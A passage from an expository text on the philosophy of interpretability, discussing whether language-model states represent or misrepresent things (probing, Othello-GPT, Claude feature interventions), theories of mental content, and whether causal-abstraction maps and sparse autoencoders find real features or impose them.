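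The clearest evidence on this comes from before transformers became dominant. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Their best probes could read the correct grammatical number from this memory with 91% accuracy in sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, but only 65% where it chose the wrong one. In sentences with an attractor and a wrong verb, accuracy fell below chance just after the attractor. This suggests that the memory often held the opposite number, which is what misrepresentation requires. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the information had gone, but in that case the probes should have been right about half the time.

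The probes did worse on these sentences even before any attractor had appeared. So the researchers nudged the LSTM's memory, just after the subject, towards a state from which the probe would predict the right number, and let the LSTM continue. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability, while its probabilities for the words between subject and verb hardly changed.

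Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. *Under the Hood* calls this a very large effect, but there were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the gain there is three sentences. Among the 369 nonsense sentences, the gain is about 18, out of more than 100 that the LSTM had got wrong. The correction fixed a minority of the errors. A stronger correction, or one made at a later word, might have fixed more, but some of the errors may have been unrelated to a wrong value.

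Another limitation is that the researchers nudged every sentence towards its correct answer, whether or not the memory was wrong. A nudge could improve the model's answers even if the memory was already right, so the correction is good evidence of misrepresentation only when combined with the probes' finding that the values were often wrong to begin with.

Other errors seem to occur later in processing. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) tested a related network on restoring missing suffixes in Basque. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even when the network had produced the wrong one, so the fault probably lay in how the network used the information. (These probes had two hidden layers, so they may also have extracted information that the network couldn't.) By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies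 the same three conditions to a small network that classifies pairs as same or different, for instance by whether two faces have the same expression. If the part that records this has the value "same" for two different expressions, and the network then gives the wrong label, the wrong value is a natural explanation for the wrong label.

All of this assumes some standard of what counts as wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a post on an internet forum, objects that a state should be able to misrepresent by its own standard, without an interpreter to judge it. A language model seems to succeed by its own standard when it predicts the next token well. If people often wrote "The keys to the cabinet is", then "is" might be a good prediction, even though it is ungrammatical. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task, so that in an agreement test the model's job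 is to choose the grammatical verb. That is enough to explain errors on the task, but it leaves open whether the model's states would be wrong about anything if no experimenter had chosen a task.

Even with a standard of error, a state could pass all three tests and still be what Ramsey calls a relay. A gun's firing pin passes the first two. It also passes the third if it sticks in the forward position, so that the gun fires as soon as someone closes the bolt, and freeing the pin stops the accidental shots. The number state in a language model is a better candidate than the pin in one respect, because the information lasts through the words between the subject and the verb. But these experiments show it determining only the form of the verb. The case for calling it a representation would be stronger if the same reversal also changed a later "they" to "it".

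### A board that the transcripts never describe

Othello-GPT, a small transformer, became the best-known test case partly because its internal states seem to serve more than one function. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses it as a central example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2023 on millions of transcripts of Othello games, each just a list of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". A player in Othello must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, but the transcripts contain no mention of colours or a board.

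At its best, the trained network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check that it had not simply memorised games, the researchers trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the game tree. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games.

Li's group then trained probes to read the contents of each square. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered why the linear probes had done so badly. The network predicts the moves of both players in turn, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move more simply than whether it is black or white. When Nanda's group labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes read about 99% of them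 correctly. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher tested for the wrong property.

To test whether the network used this information, Nanda's group added a vector to the residual stream at each layer to change a square from "yours" to "mine" or back. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues had already got similar results, even with boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. That would be hard to explain if the states merely triggered moves that had followed similar transcripts in training, since no transcript could lead to such a board. One disc also affects whether many other moves are legal, so the state for a single square has many uses. The network does not always need the board state, however, and late in a game it often selects its next move before it has computed the board, most likely because nearly every empty square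 is a legal move by then.

The network's method of working out the board is less impressive. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, a rule might change three particular squares in a row when someone has just played at the end of that row and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person who understood how one row works could apply that to any other, but the network seems to have learned different rules for different places. The investigators could not rule out that it also had a single general procedure, but they thought it more likely that it had only the local rules.

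Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a "world model". If they mean that it has states that stand for the squares of the board and uses them to choose moves, this is compatible with its use of local rules, since many such rules together can track a board accurately. But the evidence is against the stronger claim that the network has learned how Othello works in some general form. A general rule should work as well on a strange board as on a familiar one, whereas local rules should fail wherever they conflict or don't cover the position. (The experiments with impossible boards don't settle this, because the researchers put those boards directly into the activations and so largely bypassed the rules the network uses to work out the board.) Since "world model" suggests the general kind of knowledge to most readers, it is safer to say that the network represents the squares.

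### Texas, and a rhyme for "grab it"

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both a learned association between the two cities and the two-step route through Texas.

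In another experiment, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of the new line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit", and when they added features for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The features concerned a word the model had not yet written and shaped the words before it, whereas the position of a firing pin depends on what has just happened to it.

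These results are striking, but Lindsey's group chose them from among their successes. Their method, which traces features through a simplified copy of the model, gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The capital-city and rhyming experiments also start from answers the model got right, so they test whether the model uses the states, but not whether the states cause its ordinary mistakes.

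A dramatic change in a model's output isn't always good evidence of representation, either. Yetman describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and raised it to ten times its normal strength. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't, and even to identify itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks features like this appear to qualify as representations. But Harding requires the output to change in an expected way. We'd expect a state that stood for the bridge to make the model talk about bridges, but it's harder to see why it should make the model claim to be one. A milder result from the same experiment fits Harding's requirement better. When the researchers turned up a feature for brain science, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

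### Are these states stand-ins?

Yetman argues that language models work at least partly by means of representations, in the sense in which cognitive scientists use the word to explain animals. On Yetman's account, a state represents some feature of the world or the input if

- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit that information;
- doing so enables robust behaviour to do with the feature, which means behaviour that survives small changes in conditions;
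- the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Harding ties a representation to a particular task, but Yetman argues that it should be useful for more than one, just as a map of Toronto should help its owner get between any two places in the city.

The main alternative to representation that Yetman considers is a look-up table like the one Block imagined. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 12, so a system that copes with new cases must be doing something else. Othello-GPT coped even when a quarter of the game tree was left out of its training data. Yetman also cites a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty colour names with their numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they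 had paired names and codes at random. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that every name had a new code but kept its place relative to the others. The model scored 36%, although memorised pairs would have been useless.

Some critics say that models retrieve answers by matching a new input to similar old ones. For example, a translation program that has never processed "kitty" might translate it like "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such a program still has to store information about the features of words and compare new words with it, so retrieval is a way of using representations rather than an alternative to them. That reply seems to conclude too much, because Ramsey would ask whether the stored letter pairs stand for anything or merely trigger an output.

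Yetman accepts that success with new cases doesn't prove there is a representation. A driver who has never gone to the school from work could get there by using a map, by trying every road, or by always turning right in a town where that happens to work. Yetman therefore also relies on probes and interventions. Still, part of the argument depends on ruling out look-up tables, which aren't the only alternative to a representation. A large set of local rules can also handle many new cases, whether or not it uses anything like a map.

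The firing pin also seems to meet Yetman's conditions, at least in a gun that fires reliably in all weathers. The Othello states differ from it in the variety of their uses. When researchers change a square, they can predict which moves the network will treat as legal by working out what would be legal on the altered board. The same method predicts "Sacramento" when they replace Texas with California. The pin allows only one such prediction, which we can make just as easily by describing the spring and the cartridge. The evidence from the networks comes closest here to meeting Ramsey's job description challenge, because treating the state as a stand-in lets us predict a whole range of outputs.

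Yetman leaves out Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong will serve a driver who never leaves the highways, so a bad representation need not lead to failure. Researchers therefore can't find every wrong value by looking for bad outputs. But the map is still wrong about the side streets, and Harding's condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible, not that it cause harm.

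The evidence about error is nonetheless the most limited. Othello-GPT makes only about one illegal move in ten thousand, so there are few natural mistakes to trace. In the Othello and Texas experiments, the researchers inserted the wrong values themselves. Giulianelli and colleagues did trace the LSTM's natural mistakes to wrong values, but in a state with only one known use. None of these experiments examined a natural error in a state with many uses to test whether all the answers that depended on that state went wrong together.

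## What fixes what an inner state of a language model is about?

When researchers at Anthropic replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but it doesn't show what they are about. The answer would have changed in the same way whether the features stood for the two American states or for the words "Texas" and "California" and the words that tend to appear near them. To choose between these possibilities, we need a theory of content, which explains what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another.

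### A frog that can't make mistakes

Jerry Fodor explained in 1987 why the simplest theory, that a state is about whatever causes it, can't be right. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog. Flies cause a certain neural state in the frog, but occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", so the state is correct when a bee goes past. If a pellet also causes it, the content becomes "fly or bee or pellet", and the state is correct again. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory adds the cause of each apparent mistake to the state's content with another "or".

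Distance is also a problem for a purely causal theory. A dog affects someone's brain by reflecting light, which forms a pattern on the retina. Landau and Keren point out that such a theory doesn't explain why the resulting state should be about the dog and not the light or the pattern. The chain is longer for a language model. Paris affects people, people write about Paris, and their text becomes the tokens the model learns from. The nearest causes of the model's states are all pieces of text, so anyone who thinks a state is about the city needs a reason why it isn't about the text instead.

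### What a state is for

The most influential answer, shared by Dretske, Ruth Millikan and others, appeals to history. On this view, a state is about whatever its history has given it the function of carrying information about. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Similarly, frogs have fly detectors because those detectors helped earlier frogs catch flies. When a bee sets off a fly detector, the detector fails to perform its function, and misrepresentation is this kind of failure. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic.

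On such a theory, a state can be wrong most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of an animal's predator detector. One missed predator harms the animal more than many false alarms do, so evolution may favour a detector that is usually mistaken. The detector's content depends on the occasions that explain why the animal has it, even if those occasions are rare.

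Functions don't remove every ambiguity. Frogs evolved to snap at small, dark, flying things because those things were usually flies and usually food, so it is hard to say whether the frog's inner state represents "fly" or "food". Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry much about this if the theory's purpose is to help explain behaviour. That seems reasonable for the frog, since snapping at a pellet is a mistake either way. It is less reassuring for a language model, because the difference between a city and the word for it can matter.

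A well-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman would behave just as that person would, but he has no history, so his states have no functions and, on this theory, aren't about anything. Nicholas Shea, whose view Landau and Keren describe, accepts that this is true when Swampman is first created. But Shea thinks that learning, like evolution, can give states functions, so Swampman's states would start to acquire content once he had learned from some successes and failures.

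Shea's reply matters for language models because they learned, even though they didn't evolve. It also has the odd consequence that if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, only the trained network would represent anything, even though the two would respond identically to every prompt. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the trained network succeeds *because* training kept what worked, whereas the other succeeds by chance. It is harder to say whether that is a difference in what the networks represent or only in how they came about.

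### Does predicting text select for anything but text?

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself if each one is connected only to other symbols. The computer would be like a person trying to learn a first language from a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this question the vector grounding problem when it is asked about language models.

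Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in to answer one of the islanders itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus, which has never encountered a coconut, would give itself away when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions quite plausibly, so in Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story the islanders may never notice the octopus. They ask whether its signals could still be about coconuts.

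They argue that a language model has a causal connection to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often talk about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This seems a bigger problem for the claim that models carry information about particular coconuts than for the claim that they carry information about what coconuts are like.

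The harder question is whether any of a model's states have the *function* of carrying information about the world. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that learning to predict the next token could give them this function. In an example from Williams, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it, and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that outputs "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but has made the best prediction of what people write. Under training on prediction alone, this answer would never count as an error, which suggests that such training selects for tracking words. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, uses Millikan's approach and similarly concludes that the vectors some algorithms assign to words describe the contexts in which words appear, insofar as they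 describe anything.

A process that rewards only one thing can also select for the means to it. Natural selection rewarded frogs only for leaving descendants, yet their detectors are about flies, or at any rate food, because catching flies helps frogs leave descendants. Similarly, a model might predict text partly by keeping track of what the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively say this about models trained on board games, such as Othello-GPT, which tracks the board because doing so helps it predict moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that models can't represent the world because they were trained to predict the next word.

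Williams suggests that a model continuing a text by somebody who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then distort them. But it might instead rely directly on which names tend to occur together. We can't tell which it does just from knowing that its task is prediction.

### Raters, cameras and Roman concrete

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. Because the raters are supposed to prefer accurate answers, success at this stage depends on how the world is. If a state persists through this training because it carries information that helps the model give true answers, then carrying that information is the state's function. Williams agrees that this stage is different in kind. Once the raters knew about Kraków, they would mark the model down for answering "Warsaw" *because* it was false.

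Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model only borrows the raters' connection to the world. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, whereas a model that gets Poland wrong merely displeases someone who knows about Poland. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that humans have already grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people in this way, but they distinguish how a state came to be about uranium from whether it is about uranium. Most people also got their connection to uranium from someone else.

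That seems a fair answer to the charge of borrowing, but raters reward the answers they believe to be true, whether or not they are. If none of them had heard about Kraków, they would go on rewarding "Warsaw", just as training on text would. A defender can reply that raters are usually right about capitals, so the facts still explain most of the rewards. This reply is much less convincing for subjects on which raters share a misconception or can't judge the answer. The argument from later training also applies only if that training keeps a given state in place *because the state is accurate*, rather than merely leaving alone a state that the model had already acquired by predicting text.

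If content depends on what training selects for, cameras and bodies matter less than one might expect. A model that receives images may track only patterns of pixels, if that was all its training rewarded. Connecting a language model to a robot, so that it turns people's requests into commands for the robot, doesn't by itself give its states anything new to be about. And a model that has only received text can represent the world if it had the right kind of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that neither cameras nor bodies are necessary or sufficient for representing the world. They consider some newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, an interesting case because developers train them on images, language and movements together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended, which is closer to the frog's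 situation.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of what inner states are about that leaves out training history. It argues that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part's function is what it contributes to that, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming those structures was the minerals' function. By the same reasoning, if people use a model to answer questions about geography, the states that help it do so are about places, even if the model was trained only to predict text.

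This theory suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the job people have given it. It would also give content to the network with random weights as soon as someone used it. But it makes content change with the user. If a linguist used the same model only to study which words occur together, the same states would presumably be about words. A fuel gauge also depends on its users for its content, and the grounding problem was whether a model's states could be about anything without depending on users.

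### Mirrors of the world and mirrors of the text

The other main answer, the structural one, is that a set of states is about whatever it resembles in structure, provided that the system uses the resemblance. The rat's "cognitive map" is an example. Each place cell in the rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these relations between cells to find a short path to a goal.

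Language models contain structures that look similar. Williams describes a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared a standard three-dimensional chart of colours with the activations that colour words produce in three models. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, to a modest but statistically significant degree. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in other models' activations that order events by date and places by location.

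Chance resemblances are as easy to find in language models as anywhere else, and Williams points out a further problem. People use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so the statistics of colour words resemble the colours. A model that mirrored only the statistics would then mirror the colours too, by accident.

Williams therefore sets two conditions. First, the relations between the states must affect what the model does. If the neurons in someone's brain differed in colour, the differences might match something in the outside world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. Some evidence suggests that models meet this condition. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a particular vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into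 "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often, though, the vector made the right city more likely without changing the model's answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

The second condition is that the model's success depends on how closely its states match the thing in the world. To apply this condition, we have to know what counts as success, and Williams uses the model's training to decide that, as teleosemantics does. So the structural theory still has to answer questions about function.

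Williams suggests an experiment that could show whether a model exploits the structure of the world or the statistics of words, using cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. Whichever change improved the model's performance more would indicate which structure it exploits. Better performance would mean better predictions for a model trained only on prediction, and more accurate answers for one that had also learned from raters.

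In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this. They found directions in two models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and moved the activations for a city towards or away from its true location. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. Williams notes that both models were trained only to predict text, so true answers were the wrong measure of their success. Chen's group also didn't compare their results with the statistics of words. The experiment gives some support to the view that models represent places, but it doesn't rule out the alternative.

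### Does any feature have a meaning of its own?

So far we have assumed that each state has its own content. Holists about meaning deny this for words, holding that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other words in the language. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that language models fit this view well, since they place words with similar meanings close together. The words near a given word matter, rather than its position.

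Grindrod warns that even if an activation is a sum of features, as sparse autoencoders model it, it doesn't follow that the meaning of "king" is a combination of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each with a fixed meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could use some strips in many different words, but no strip would be a piece of any word's meaning.

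The features also don't look like basic units of meaning. Grindrod examines how a small model processes the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*. Only four features contribute noticeably, and by far the strongest is for "grow" and its variants. The others respond to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they explain the meaning of "growing" mostly in terms of "grow". Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same web of similarities as words and don't form a more basic level beneath it.

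Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a well-known objection to holism. Two words may be close together in one model's space and far apart in another's, so it is unclear which model's distances fix their meaning. Grindrod responds by comparing which words are nearest neighbours in each space. This allows meanings to be roughly the same, which may be enough in practice. If only exact sameness counted, any small update to a model could change the content of all its states at once. We then couldn't say that the model had stopped being wrong about Texas, because its old and new states would be about different things.

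Grindrod's claim is about how models capture word meanings, and it is compatible with the experiments on single features. A feature for Texas may lead to "Austin" only because of how the rest of the network responds to it. But a web of similarities can't by itself determine whether a state is about a place or a word, because the whole web might be about words. A holist still needs something else, such as function or use, to connect the web to the world.

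### How much depends on the theory

These theories agree on some cases. A state that tracks whether "keys" is singular or plural is about a property of words, and training on text gives it a function concerning that property. The states that track squares in Othello-GPT are almost as easy to interpret, since tracking the board is a good way to predict moves. The theories disagree mainly about cities, colours and other things outside the text. If content depends on training history, there is a stronger case that a chatbot represents Paris if it learned from well-informed raters than if it only learned to predict text. If content depends on current use, both models can represent Paris. The structural theory can't settle either case until someone completes the experiment that Williams proposes.

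Disagreement over what a model's inner states are about seems to leave the concept of representation incomplete rather than empty, because the findings about those states don't change with the theory. For example, the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" has that effect whichever theory is right about what it represents. Part of the disagreement is also empirical, since it concerns whether a model's success depends on matching the world or matching the text. To say that a model misrepresents Poland's capital, a researcher still has to specify the standard the model falls short of, such as accurate answers or likely text.

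However, no experiment on the network can show whether its history or its present use sets that standard. In the Kraków case, people can agree about the model's activations and predict that it will say "Warsaw", but still disagree about whether the state behind that answer is mistaken. Some philosophers take such disagreements as a sign that the explainer chooses the state's content.

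## Do the methods discover representations or impose them?

The debate over what a network's states are about assumes that researchers have already found those states. But some of their methods also find "representations" in networks that have learned nothing. If a method would find a representation in any network, finding one isn't evidence that the network represents anything.

Critics ask how much of what researchers read out of neural networks comes from the decoder. With a complicated enough decoder, one could read *Hamlet* out of a phone book, but the decoder would have to supply the play.

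### A map that does all the work

Researchers often explain a network by matching it to a simple algorithm. In causal abstraction, they look for a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing an activation has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test is uninformative unless researchers limit the kinds of mapping they allow.

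One of their tasks uses texts that introduce Juana and then Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this stores whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To check whether a model works this way, researchers also run it on a text in which the giver was named first. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores the giver's position from that run into the run on the original text. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

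The fact may be spread over many entries of the activation, so researchers train an alignment map, φ, to find it. The map turns the activation *h* into a new list of numbers, φ(*h*), in which a few entries stand for the algorithm's variable. The researchers swap those entries, use the inverse map φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into an activation, and run the rest of the model.

Now suppose φ can be as complicated as we like. If every text leaves a different activation, the activation identifies the text, so φ can in effect look up the text and run the algorithm on it. It puts the result, "named first" or "named second", in one entry and keeps the identity of the text in the others. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can use the new value and the identity of the original text to work out what the algorithm would answer, then return an activation that makes the model give that answer. The swap has exactly the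 predicted effect, even if the model never kept track of who was named first. For an algorithm with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet this condition, if we ignore rounding.
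- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem is still damaging to the method, which was supposed to identify which of those algorithms the network uses.

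In practice, the maps worked even on models that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. With random starting weights, models of every size matched the algorithm after 100% of the swaps. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible enough map could match it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

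Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which in these experiments are essentially rotations of the space of activations. A rotation can only regroup what weighted sums could already extract from the activation, so it can't look up a text or compare two names. With linear maps, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

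This leaves researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss whatever the network encodes non-linearly. With more flexible maps, they may find things that the map supplied, and they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

The best reason to assume linear encoding is probably that each part of a transformer begins by rescaling the residual stream and taking weighted sums of it. Anything a weighted sum can extract is therefore immediately available to the next layer. But later layers can also do non-linear work, so a network need not encode everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks don't. Some of the other exceptions they cite are weaker. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the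 plane that contains it.

Researchers can also test a map on new cases without assuming linear encoding. A flexible map that Sutter's group trained on texts with one set of names failed on texts with different names. If the map had found how the model itself encodes the giver, it should have worked on the new names too.

The theorem refutes the idea that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map matches the two, but it doesn't refute the concept of representation, which requires the network itself to use the state. With a flexible map, the interpretation happens outside the network, just as the hiker who reads Ramsey's compass isn't part of the compass. The experiments on grammatical number and Othello-GPT mostly avoid this problem because they changed activations along simple directions. The Othello researchers also checked their more complex probes against an untrained network.

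### Is there one true list of features?

The features for Texas and "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation *x* as *Dz*. Each column of *D*, the dictionary, is a direction in the space of activations, and *z* lists how much of each direction to use. The dictionary usually has many more directions than *x* has entries. Training looks for the dictionary and the codes *z* that make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

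||x − Dz||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, ||z||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *z*, so it is smaller when most entries are zero. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity.

Dhor and Chen (2026) point out in *Intrinsic Structure* that this formula covers only the activations of one layer, not the computation that produced them or what later layers do with them. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that the network uses the features. Researchers have to establish that separately, as Lindsey's group did by replacing Texas features with California ones.

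Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's own basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In an autoencoder with 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in one half that size, including a unit that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding units like these to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so its set of units was incomplete.

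A bigger dictionary can fill gaps, but it can also combine features that a smaller one keeps separate. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six units, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A dictionary with nine units can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. The penalty on *z* favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

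To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had only 2,304 directions and used about four to rebuild each original. These reconstructions accounted for 55% of the variance in the large dictionary. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick the original direction from five candidates using only descriptions of its parts, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

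The remaining 45% of the variance may include units that don't break down so neatly. But the results still show that the size of the dictionary partly determines which features researchers report. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a size that suits the job. This is sensible for detecting or steering a behaviour, but it doesn't help much in finding out how the model itself divides up the world.

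These results undermine the inference from "the dictionary has a unit for Einstein" to "the model has a single, basic unit for Einstein". They don't show that the features aren't representations. A map of France and a map of Lyon can both represent Lyon, in different detail, and neither has to be the canonical one. Similarly, a state for blue squares can represent blue squares even if it is made of a state for blue and a state for squares.

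### The same data, different dictionaries

Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can also disagree if they start from different random weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an earlier finding that the overlap between standard autoencoders can be as low as 30%, but they think researchers have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from it. To measure agreement, they pair each direction in one dictionary with one in the other and average the cosine similarities of the pairs, ignoring sign. Identical dictionaries score 1. They tested a version called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero instead of penalising large codes. On activations from a language model, it scored about 0.80.

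They also give conditions under which the dictionary must be unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The reconstruction must be perfect, the data must be varied enough, and no two different codes with at most *k* non-zero entries may produce the same activation. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 16 known features, with three active at a time. TopK scored 0.97 at recovering the features, and a standard autoencoder scored 0.63.

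That is a good answer to the claim that sparse autoencoders are bound to be unstable. But in the artificial test, the researchers gave TopK the right number of features and the right value of *k*, both of which are unknown for a language model. Different runs may also agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share the same error.

Dhor and Chen blame the instability on the standard objective, because it doesn't require the features of one layer to develop in a regular way into those of the next. They propose instead a set of numbers that summarise how activations change from layer to layer, and prove that researchers can estimate these numbers reliably from data. However, they found that the patterns associated with these numbers were worse than a standard statistical summary at predicting which changes would disrupt a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. They conclude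 that being able to estimate a quantity reliably is different from being able to interpret it. If so, replacing features with a more stable quantity may mean giving up the descriptions that made features useful.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Since a dictionary may have tens of thousands of units, researchers often use another language model to interpret them. The model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the unit. If its judgments are accurate, the unit gets a high interpretability score.

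Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random copies got similar scores. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so nothing in the activations could identify the word. Scores then fell almost to chance.

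The likely reason is that a random network scrambles the differences between words without erasing them. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit that is active only for "rugby", and the description "the word *rugby*" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation by measuring how many different words activate each unit. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they concerned something more abstract. In the random copies, most units responded to only one or a few words, regardless of layer.

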